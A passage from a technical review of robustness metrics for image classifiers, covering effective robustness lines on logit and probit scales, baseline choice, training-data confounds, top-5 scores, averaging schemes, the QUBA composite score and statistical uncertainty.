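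The straight line fits worse at lower clean accuracies. For the older Fisher vector classifier, whose clean accuracy is 35.1%, it predicts 18.8% on ImageNetV2. The measured accuracy was 24.1%, a residual of +5.3 points. The line predicts a negative accuracy for any classifier whose clean accuracy is below 18.2%.

### Image difficulty, model skill and the probit scale

Recht and colleagues got a better fit with a probit scale, which is very similar to the logit scale. The probit scale replaces an accuracy $x$ with $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

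They also showed how a straight line on this scale could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $q$ and each network a skill $s$, and the network classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-q)$. Suppose also that the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The network's accuracy is the average of $\Phi(s-q)$ over the images.

To compute this average, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable independent of $q$. By definition, $\Phi(s-q)$ is the probability that $Z\le s-q$, or equivalently that $Z+q\le s$. The sum $Z+q$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. The accuracy is therefore

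$$\alpha=P(Z+q\le s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Now take a clean test set with parameters $\mu_1,\sigma_1$ and a shifted one with $\mu_2,\sigma_2$. On the probit scale, each accuracy is a linear function of the same skill $s$. Solving the first equation for $s$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(S)=u\,\Phi^{-1}(C)+v,\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}},\qquad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}} .$$

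If the shifted images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the clean ones, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is negative. Every network's accuracy then falls by the same amount on the probit scale. The five classifiers come close to this pattern.

| Classifier | Clean, probit | ImageNetV2, probit | Loss, probit | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 11.3 |
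| VGG-19 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | −0.38 | −0.70 | 0.32 | 11.0 |

A constant drop on the probit scale equals the most percentage points near 50% accuracy and fewer towards 0% or 100%. This explains why the Fisher vector classifier loses fewer points than AlexNet even though it is no more robust.

The choice of scale matters most for very accurate networks. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy covers 0.25 units on the probit scale, while going from 89% to 99% covers 1.10. Suppose a network has 99% clean accuracy and 95% on ImageNetV2. The straight line predicts 89.7% on ImageNetV2, so the network would seem 5.3 points more robust than expected. A constant probit loss of 0.34 predicts 97.7%, which puts the same network 2.7 points below expectation.

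Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Some evidence supports its idea that shifted test sets contain harder images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores images by how much networks confuse them with other classes, and finds higher average scores in shifted test sets than in the original. But the model gives each network a single skill for both test sets, so it can't represent an architecture that is particularly good with, say, hidden objects. Such an architecture would lie above the line, and finding one would show that the model needs more than one skill per network.

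Miller and colleagues derived a similar line in a different way. They consider two classes of images, described by $d$ numbers each, which scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is correct with probability $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. The shift moves the centre from $\mu$ to $a\mu+b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to $g\sigma$. Then

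$$\Phi^{-1}(S)=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(C)+\frac{b}{g\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The last term is the classifier's distance from the line. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ times $b/(g\sigma)$. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.0026. The argument fails if the classifier has learned something about $\Delta$, for example from extra training data that contains the shift.

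### Choosing the baseline networks

A network's effective robustness depends on which networks count as standard, because the line is fitted to those. In their testbed, Taori and colleagues include networks trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply combinations of common image alterations, among the standard ones. They class networks trained with mixup or CutMix, which blend two training images or paste part of one into another, as robustness interventions and leave them out of the fit. There are reasons for this division, but someone else could have drawn it differently, and modern training recipes often combine methods from both groups.

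If a whole family of networks lies above the others, including it in the baseline also hides part of its advantage. Suppose transformers were always two points more accurate under shift than CNNs with the same clean accuracy. The transformers would have an effective robustness of +2 against a line fitted to the CNNs alone, but only +1 against a line fitted to equal numbers of both, where the CNNs would have −1.

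The difference between the two families is two points either way. In general, for networks $f$ and $g$,

$$\rho_f-\rho_g=(S_f-S_g)-\big[\beta(C_f)-\beta(C_g)\big].$$

If two networks have equal clean accuracy, the bracket is zero and the line does not affect the comparison. The slope matters more as the gap in clean accuracy grows. The 95% interval for the slope on ImageNetV2 is 1.07 to 1.19, so a network that leads by eight points on clean images should lead by 8.6 to 9.5 points under shift. Engstrom and colleagues found a slope of 1.01 after correcting the test set's matching bias, and with that slope the network should lead by only 8.1 points.

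*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, uses "effective robustness" to mean the retention ratio, so the name alone doesn't identify the measure. As a check, the study also computes residuals from probit lines fitted to three different sets of baseline networks. The ratio and the residuals must rank networks with equal clean accuracy in the same order, but they can disagree when clean accuracy differs. The ratio rose as training went on, with a correlation of 0.978. But among the networks trained to imitate another network, shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the fitted line predicted from the gains in clean accuracy.

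Comparisons of new architectures also tend to extend the line beyond the accuracies of the networks used to fit it. No standard network in the testbed of Taori and colleagues has a clean accuracy above 85%. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, has a clean accuracy of 88.3% and loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is 1.1 points by the logit line, but would be about 3.0 by the straight line of Recht and colleagues. The two studies used slightly different baselines and image files, but most of the difference probably comes from the shape of the line. Many current networks are at least as accurate as EfficientNet-L2, so the choice of line affects them too.

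On ImageNet-A, a single line does not fit the results even after logit scaling. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50, which helped to screen the images, score close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. Almost every newer network would look very robust if measured against a single line fitted to older ones.

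### Networks trained on different data

Clean accuracy on ImageNet is a fair baseline for networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained on other images is at a disadvantage on ImageNet, so the fitted line predicts too low an accuracy for it under distribution shift, which makes the network appear robust.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed this by swapping the clean test set. It compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures from Flickr, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC networks were generally above the ImageNet networks when the clean set was ImageNet, but mostly below them when it was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the clean images came from the other group's training data.

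Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies together. If $x$ and $y$ are a network's accuracies on the two clean sets, the baseline is a plane,

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b,$$

and effective robustness is again $S-\beta(x,y)$. To fit the plane, they trained networks on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. The table shows the results for ImageNet and LAION. Effective robustness is the average for 14 CLIP networks trained on 15 million LAION pictures.

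| Shifted set | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both clean sets | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

When networks have different training data, accuracy on ImageNet alone predicts very little about their accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Using accuracy on both clean sets gives a good fit, and the apparent advantage of the CLIP networks disappears. The plane fitted to both accuracies also worked for networks that were not used to fit it. Downloaded CLIP networks with transformer encoders, trained on LAION, had an average effective robustness of +22.6 points with ImageNet alone and +1.3 with both sets.

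Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP networks used without fine-tuning are no more robust than standard classifiers. This is true by their definition of robustness, but correcting for the second clean set may remove some of what people want from a robust network. Sketches are common in LAION, so a LAION test set probably measures part of the same ability as ImageNet-Sketch, and the correction attributes that ability to the training data. This is appropriate for judging whether the CLIP method or the architecture deserves credit, but the higher accuracy is still useful to someone who needs to classify sketches.

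Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these test sets may already be familiar to networks trained on so many web pictures. Their method also requires knowing each network's training data, which many companies keep private. It doesn't remove every difference, since some networks made by combining the weights of a CLIP network before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet were still 10.2 points above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch.

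Experiments by Miller and colleagues suggest that part of the usual accuracy drop comes from training on the clean distribution. They tested ImageNet-trained networks, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of similar pictures. These networks formed a separate line, with smaller drops than networks trained on CIFAR-10. They still did worse on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, so the newer pictures also seem to be harder for current methods. Networks trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were on the same line as networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

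### How often the line holds

Miller and colleagues collected the broadest evidence for the line, from more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, $R^2$ was 0.997 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2, 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Transformers, CNNs and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same trend, as did networks at different stages of training. Miller and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture may have no effect on the gap between clean and shifted accuracy.

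Model size seems to matter just as little on CNS-Bench. When Dünkel and colleagues removed the linear effect of clean accuracy, the number of parameters no longer explained the advantage of larger models.

However, differences that matter in a comparison can remain even when $R^2$ is high, because $R^2$ measures errors relative to the whole range of accuracies, which is very wide in these studies. In one of the ImageNetV2 fits by Shi and colleagues, $R^2$ was 0.990 but the average error was still 1.4 points, more than the lead that decides many architecture rankings. Some of the scatter has nothing to do with architecture. Taori and colleagues list two ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources that both have 76.1% clean accuracy but differ by 0.4 points in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

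Some shifts produce no clear line. In the Camelyon17 dataset, networks detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital not in the training data. Among networks with 95% clean accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each network didn't remove the variation.

A line also fits poorly for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. Miller and colleagues' theory predicts a line if the shift changes only the overall size of the variation among pixels, not its pattern. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes the pattern because it alters each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The lines were clearer for corruptions of ImageNet than for the same corruptions of CIFAR-10.

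### When better networks do worse under shift

A downward slope would be a more serious problem than a noisy line, because the network with the highest clean accuracy would then be a worse choice for shifted images. Earlier studies had almost never found one, but in *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported downward slopes in several real-world datasets. ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Earlier studies may have missed the pattern partly because they compared only similar models.

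*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one cause of a reversed trend, where networks with higher clean accuracy do worse under shift. Its experiments use handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label, but less reliably in the shifted test set. Clean and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the trend reversed when many were. The reversal occurred only when networks trained long enough to fit the wrong labels exactly, and stopping earlier restored the usual trend. ImageNet also contains many wrong labels, yet its networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 still rises with their accuracy on ImageNet, so wrong labels alone evidently aren't enough to cause the reversal.

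The relationship can also be curved. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy on different parts of a dataset and finds a crescent-shaped pattern when networks can rely on misleading cues. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) showed that when accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer follow one too. This is the basis of a popular way to estimate the line without labelled test images. In the crescent-shaped cases, however, agreement lay above accuracy, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

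Averaging over a shifted test set can hide subsets of images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse, even when the line fits the whole set well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted images for such subsets. They used one group of models to select the images and a separate group to test the result.

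| Shifted set | Correlation, all images | Images selected | Correlation, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.86 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.60 |
| Wildlife photographs from another location | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 |

On the X-rays, the trend was reversed for more than three-quarters of the images, but the rest were enough to make the overall correlation strongly positive. In PACS, which tests networks on sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal contained only 6% of the images.

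Searching thousands of images for a negative correlation will probably find a small subset that has one, so the PACS result is not surprising. The X-ray result is much harder to dismiss. Salaudeen and colleagues also checked whether the selected images were simply difficult. The correlation was close to zero on the images that models misclassified most often, and it stayed strongly positive on random subsets. These checks make random label errors an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out wrong labels that weaker models happen to predict.

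One objection is that a cue isn't misleading if it helps on the shifted set as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the clean and shifted images may share the same bias, so a model can score well on average while failing a particular group of patients. The selected X-rays do differ from the rest in the patients' sex, race and medical conditions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the link between the source of the data and the label changes from training to testing. Accuracy on the worst-performing group under shift did not follow a line when plotted against the same measure on clean data.

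Salaudeen and colleagues did not search any ImageNet test sets, so the size of such subsets in ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet remains unclear. The result matters for comparing architectures because different designs may rely on different misleading cues. When the researchers selected images using some architecture families and evaluated other families on those images, the correlation changed in strength but remained reversed. Two networks could therefore be the same height above the line and still fail on different images.

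## Top-5 scores, averages and composite scores

The measures so far compare top-1 accuracy on one clean test set with top-1 accuracy on one shifted test set. Some comparisons use top-5 accuracy, and most combine results from several test sets into a single number. Either choice, or chance alone, can change which network scores higher.

### A top-5 ratio that favours AlexNet

The normalised top-5 score is the retention ratio with top-5 accuracy in both places,

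$$R_5=\frac{S_5}{C_5}.$$

Recht and colleagues published top-5 accuracies for all three versions of ImageNetV2, which differ in how readily people recognised the labelled object. On the original images, top-5 accuracy is 92.9% for ResNet-50 and 79.1% for AlexNet. Each cell below lists ResNet-50 first and AlexNet second. The error ratio is again shifted error divided by clean error.

| Version | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Normalised top-5 score | Error ratio |
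|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 84.7 / 67.4 | 0.912 / 0.852 | 2.15 / 1.56 |
| Threshold0.7 | 92.0 / 75.9 | 0.990 / 0.960 | 1.13 / 1.15 |
| TopImages | 94.7 / 81.8 | 1.019 / 1.034 | 0.75 / 0.87 |

On TopImages, AlexNet is more robust by normalised top-5 score. ResNet-50 is more robust by error ratio, because it makes 25% fewer errors than on the original images, while AlexNet makes only 13% fewer. On MatchedFrequency, the normalised score favours ResNet-50 and the error ratio favours AlexNet. ResNet-50 is at least 12 points more accurate throughout.

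### Why the score misleads

AlexNet scores higher than ResNet-50 on TopImages mainly because TopImages is easier than the original test set. A score above 1 means that a network is more accurate on TopImages, and a network with low clean accuracy has more room to improve. ResNet-50's score can't exceed $1/0.929$, or 1.08, even if it classifies every image correctly, while AlexNet's could reach 1.26. AlexNet is also slightly ahead with top-1 accuracy, with a ratio of 1.030 against 1.026, so using top-5 accuracy only widens the gap.

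It widens the gap because accuracies near 100% are squeezed together. Recht and colleagues fitted lines to top-1 and top-5 accuracies on all three versions, and only the line for top-5 on TopImages had a slope clearly below 1 (0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.91). They could not tell whether the ceiling at 100% caused this or whether researchers had tuned newer networks to the original images. A line with this slope through ResNet-50's result predicts 82.6% for AlexNet, which would be a normalised score of 1.044. AlexNet's actual score of 1.034 is lower than expected from its clean accuracy.

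Top-5 accuracy also does not penalize some confusions. The workers who selected the ImageNetV2 images had instructions to accept pictures even if they contained other objects, so a network may rank another object first and the labelled one third. Some ImageNet classes overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile", or "tusker" and "Indian elephant". Not penalizing these mix-ups is fair when the label is arbitrary. But top-5 accuracy also does not drop when a shift makes a network less sure of a clearly visible object, as long as the right class stays among its first five guesses.

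Top-5 accuracy also depends on the number of classes, though this doesn't affect ImageNetV2, which has all 1,000. On a test set with 200 classes, random guessing gives a top-5 accuracy of 2.5% if the evaluation rules out the other 800, compared with 0.5% for 1,000 classes. The effect on trained networks is larger. Suppose the correct class has the 21st-highest score out of 1,000. If the 200 permitted classes are a random selection, about four of the 20 classes above it remain, which moves it up to fifth place. Five guesses among 200 classes are therefore roughly equivalent to 25 among 1,000. With the 16 categories of LAION-C, five random guesses would include the correct one 31% of the time. As with top-1 accuracy, the clean accuracy in the denominator must therefore cover the same classes.

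### When top-5 accuracy is still useful

Top-5 accuracy is informative when no network is close to 100%. Excluding AlexNet and the similarly accurate SqueezeNets, the top-5 accuracies of the CNNs that Recht and colleagues tested span 7.6 points on the original images, 6.2 on TopImages and 11.6 on MatchedFrequency. MatchedFrequency, the harder version, therefore separates the networks better.

Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy also helps, since normalisation then matters little. The first version of MobileNet has a clean top-5 accuracy of 90.0%, and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, has 89.1%. But ResNet-18 is ahead on all three versions of ImageNetV2, by 0.5 to 0.8 points. On MatchedFrequency, MobileNet loses 10.6 points of top-5 accuracy and ResNet-18 loses 8.9. MobileNet also loses more top-1 accuracy, 13.6 points compared with 12.6.

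When top-1 and top-5 accuracy are both reported, subtracting top-1 from top-5 gives the share of images for which the classifier ranks the correct class second to fifth.

| Network and test set | Correct class first (%) | Second to fifth (%) | Lower (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 76.1 | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, MatchedFrequency | 63.3 | 21.4 | 15.3 |
| AlexNet, original | 56.5 | 22.6 | 20.9 |
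| AlexNet, MatchedFrequency | 44.0 | 23.4 | 32.6 |

ResNet-50 and AlexNet both lose between 12 and 13 points of top-1 accuracy. ResNet-50 loses less than two-thirds as many points of top-5 accuracy, while AlexNet loses almost as many as it does in top-1. This difference matters for a photo-tagging tool that offers five suggestions, but it is poor evidence that ResNet-50 is more robust. On the probit scale, which stretches differences near 100%, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy falls more than AlexNet's (0.44 versus 0.36).

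### Top-5 distance

Top-5 distance, unlike top-5 accuracy, measures how much a network's five highest-ranked classes change over a short sequence of images. The sequences come from ImageNet-P, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* introduced alongside ImageNet-C. In each sequence, an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time.

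Let $\tau(x)$ be the network's ranking of the classes for frame $x$, and let $d$ be a penalty that is zero if two rankings have the same top five in the same order. The penalty grows as classes trade places or drop out of the list. For a sequence of $n$ frames, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n}d\big(\tau(x_j),\tau(x_{j-1})\big).$$

Noise frames have no natural order, so the benchmark compares each one with the clean first image. It averages the distance over all sequences of one type, divides by AlexNet's result, and then averages over types to give a score where lower is better.

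This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a network that predicts the same five wrong classes for every frame has a perfect distance of zero and a top-5 accuracy of zero. ImageNet-P also has a simpler measure of stability, which is how often the top prediction changes between neighbouring frames. For ResNet-18, it changes 15.6% of the time when the image is gradually rescaled. Real networks can also differ in how they rank on accuracy and stability. VGG networks do worse than ResNets on corrupted images but can be equally or more stable on these sequences. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 improved its results on ImageNet-C but made it less stable on ImageNet-P.

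### Ways of averaging

The simplest way to summarize accuracy on several shifted test sets is to take the arithmetic mean. The mean gives each set the same nominal weight, but the sets on which networks differ most have the most influence on the ranking. Strong networks differ especially widely on ImageNet-A, so it can easily affect the ranking more than a set like ImageNetV2. Pooling all images and computing one accuracy instead weights each set by its size, so ImageNet-Sketch would count almost seven times as much as ImageNet-A.

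Averaging retention ratios adds another choice if clean accuracy varies between test sets, as it should when each set has its own classes. One can average the ratios, or divide the average shifted accuracy by the average clean accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{S_k}{C_k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k C_k}.$$

The second formula averages the same ratios, weighted by clean accuracy, so it gives more weight to test sets with easy classes. In this invented example, both networks have a clean accuracy of 75% on the first set's classes and 99% on the second's.

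| Network | Shifted accuracy, first set (%) | Shifted accuracy, second set (%) | Mean of ratios | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45.0 | 69.3 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Q | 53.3 | 59.4 | 0.655 | 0.648 |

Q does better by the mean of ratios, and P does better by the ratio of means. The mCE on ImageNet-C uses both methods. It takes a ratio of sums across severities for each corruption type, then averages those ratios across corruption types.

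The geometric mean multiplies $K$ ratios and takes the $K$th root,

$$G=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big)^{1/K}.$$

Doubling any one ratio has the same effect on $G$, whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Hesse and colleagues use this mean for their out-of-domain score so that results on different scales contribute equally. For corruptions, they use the arithmetic mean, as is usual for ImageNet-C.

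The geometric mean has the advantage that the choice of reference network can't change the ranking. In the earlier mCE example, changing the reference reversed the order of networks F and G. Their geometric mean errors are 36.3% and 36.7%. Dividing by a reference's errors multiplies both means by the same factor, so F stays slightly ahead with any reference.

Average rank doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it discards the size of the differences between them. In the top-5 results on TopImages, the networks in 12th and 22nd place are 0.4 points apart, while those in 61st and 62nd place are 7.1 points apart. ResNet-152's top-5 rank rose from 22nd on the original images to 12th on TopImages, although its top-1 rank stayed at 21st.

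Hesse and colleagues also object that ranks depend on which other networks are in the table. Suppose X beats Y on two test sets and loses on a third, so X's average rank is 1.33 and Y's is 1.67. If the table then gains two networks that fall between Y and X on the third set and behind both on the others, X's average rank becomes 2 while Y's stays at 1.67. Y overtakes X even though neither network's results have changed.

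### One low result in a geometric mean

The geometric mean is very sensitive to a result near zero. In the table, a network keeps 64% of its accuracy on each of four test sets, and only the ratio for the fifth changes.

| Fifth ratio | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.064 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.0064 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.0002 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

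In both of the last two rows, the network is useless on the fifth set, but the score in the last row is half the score in the row before it. If the fifth ratio were exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other four.

Hesse and colleagues do report a score of 0.13. Their results include two versions of EfficientNet-v2-L, a large CNN, trained on different data. The QUBA score in the last column combines nine properties of a network.

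| Training data | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | Out-of-domain ratio | QUBA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet-21k | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The versions are almost equally good on clean and corrupted images, so an out-of-domain ratio of 0.13 is surprising. A single bad test set probably can't explain it. If the other four ratios were 0.64, the fifth would have to be about 0.0002, which means an accuracy of 0.02%, worse than random guessing on any of the five sets.

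Four of the sets have 16 categories, so guessing gives 6.25% on each. If the network failed on all four but kept a ratio of 0.64 on ImageNet-R, the score of 0.13 would imply an accuracy of about 7.5% on each of the four, slightly better than guessing. This seems more plausible. The much smaller EfficientNet-v2-S trained on ImageNet-21k also scores 0.13, which suggests a common cause. The cause could be a real weakness, or an error in preprocessing or in converting the 1,000 classes to 16 categories. The combined score can't distinguish between these, but five separate accuracies would at least show which sets were affected.

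The two outliers also affect the comparison between training datasets. Fourteen CNNs have an average out-of-domain ratio of 0.60 whether they trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, so the larger dataset appears to make no difference. Without the S and L versions of EfficientNet-v2, the averages are about 0.62 for ImageNet-1k and 0.68 for ImageNet-21k.

### The QUBA score

QUBA stands for "Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy". Hesse and colleagues designed it to avoid the problems of plain averages and ranks. They express each property $s_i$ as a number of standard deviations $\sigma_i$ above the mean $\mu_i$ of their 326 models, and take a weighted average:

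$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9}w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The sign is reversed for calibration error and the number of parameters, where lower is better. Each mean and standard deviation excludes the top and bottom 10% of models.

| Property | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
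| Corruption robustness | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Out-of-domain robustness | 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error (mismatch between confidence and accuracy) | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 |
| Class balance (evenness across classes) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Object focus (independence from the background) | 1/2 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Shape bias (reliance on shape over texture) | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 55 | 43 |

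Because the means and standard deviations are fixed, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. The choice of models used to compute these statistics also has little effect on the ranking. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed them from random samples of 100 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

The weights add up to 6, so out-of-domain robustness has only one-eighteenth of the total weight. This explains how the ImageNet-21k version of EfficientNet-v2-L can have a higher QUBA score than the ImageNet-1k version, even though its out-of-domain ratio is 3.4 standard deviations lower. The lower ratio reduces its score by only 0.19, while better object focus and shape bias add about 0.20.

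Model size affects the QUBA score much more than out-of-domain robustness does. An extra 43 million parameters lower the score as much as a 0.45 drop in the out-of-domain ratio. SigLIP2-L, a vision-language model with 882 million parameters, has the highest shifted accuracy of all 326 models on the five out-of-domain sets but the lowest QUBA score, −3.45, of which its size accounts for −3.2. The default score is therefore no guide to robustness under distribution shift, though it may suit someone who needs a small all-round model, and users can change the weights.

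Measuring scores in standard deviations doesn't prevent outliers from dominating either. As a check, Hesse and colleagues replaced their adversarial test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that defeats nearly every network trained without adversarial examples. The mean fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. One adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B scored 0.72, nearly 23 standard deviations above the mean, and its QUBA score rose from 0.36 to 1.45. The top five models were now all adversarially trained, even though the adversarial test has only one-eighteenth of the weight.

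### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample of the images it could have contained. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.0 percentage point at 50% accuracy, ±0.9 at 72% and ±0.4 at 95%. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it is at most ±0.44. The interval covers only random sampling error, not the effect of how the dataset's makers selected the images, which is far larger for ImageNetV2 scores.

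Two networks usually face the same images, and using this makes a comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the share of images that only the first network gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b-c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference between their scores. Suppose the networks score 72.2% and 71.2% on 10,000 images, where only the first is right on $b=4.5\%$ of images and only the second on $c=3.5\%$. The first network's lead of one point has a 95% interval of ±0.55, so it is probably real. Treating the two scores as if they came from different images would give ±1.25, which is too wide to tell the networks apart. Calculating the narrower interval requires each network's answers to individual images, which a table of accuracies doesn't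 contain.

A paired bootstrap does the same by simulation. It draws a random sample of $n$ images from the test set, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between the networks, scoring both on the same sample. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The method also works for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a geometric mean over test sets. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million files but only 50,000 independent photographs, and a photograph that is hard to classify is likely to be hard in all 75 of its corrupted copies. The bootstrap should therefore draw each photograph together with all of its copies.

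A ratio inherits uncertainty from both of its parts. If the clean and shifted images are different photographs, the standard error of $R=S/C$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(R)\approx R\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(S)}{S}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(C)}{C}\Big)^2}.$$

For the top-5 scores on TopImages, this gives 1.019 ± 0.005 for ResNet-50 and 1.034 ± 0.011 for AlexNet. Their difference is 0.015 ± 0.012, so AlexNet's lead is unlikely to be chance. A larger test set would only confirm that lead, because the problem is the measure itself. With top-1 accuracy, AlexNet's lead is 0.004 ± 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero. The formula needs another term for ImageNet-C, because the shifted images are altered copies of the clean ones and $S$ and $C$ are therefore correlated. Sampling each photograph together with its copies accounts for this correlation automatically.

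### Variation between training runs

All of these intervals treat the trained network as fixed. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. A number called the seed controls both, so training again with another seed produces a slightly different network. A claim about an architecture should hold for most such networks, and testing one of them on more images can't show that it does.

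If researchers train each of two architectures $m$ times, and accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, seed variation alone gives the difference between their average accuracies a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 points, the uncertainty (two standard errors) is about ±1.4 points with one run of each architecture and about ±0.6 with five.

An experiment by Recht and colleagues suggests that clean accuracy varies little. They trained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images for testing, and top-5 accuracy stayed between 92.55% and 92.62%. This close agreement is partly luck, because changing the test images alone should have produced a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The experiment provides no evidence about variation under distribution shift, which may be larger.

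Large collections of public models can only partly substitute for repeated training, because they usually contain one set of weights per architecture and recipe. The same network may also enter a comparison several times. When Hesse and colleagues compared 13 self-supervised networks with 13 supervised counterparts, the supervised group contained only seven different networks, with ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S appearing four times each. An ordinary t-test treats the 13 entries as independent, so it makes the group's average look more certain than it is.

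## Training recipe, training data and preprocessing

A classifier's score depends on its architecture, but also on the training images, the augmentation, the optimiser, the number of epochs (passes through the training images), and the resizing and cropping of the test images. These other choices can change shifted accuracy by ten points or more, while many published leads of one architecture over another are only a few points. Differences in these choices explain much of the disagreement over whether transformers are more robust than CNNs.

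### The early claim for transformers

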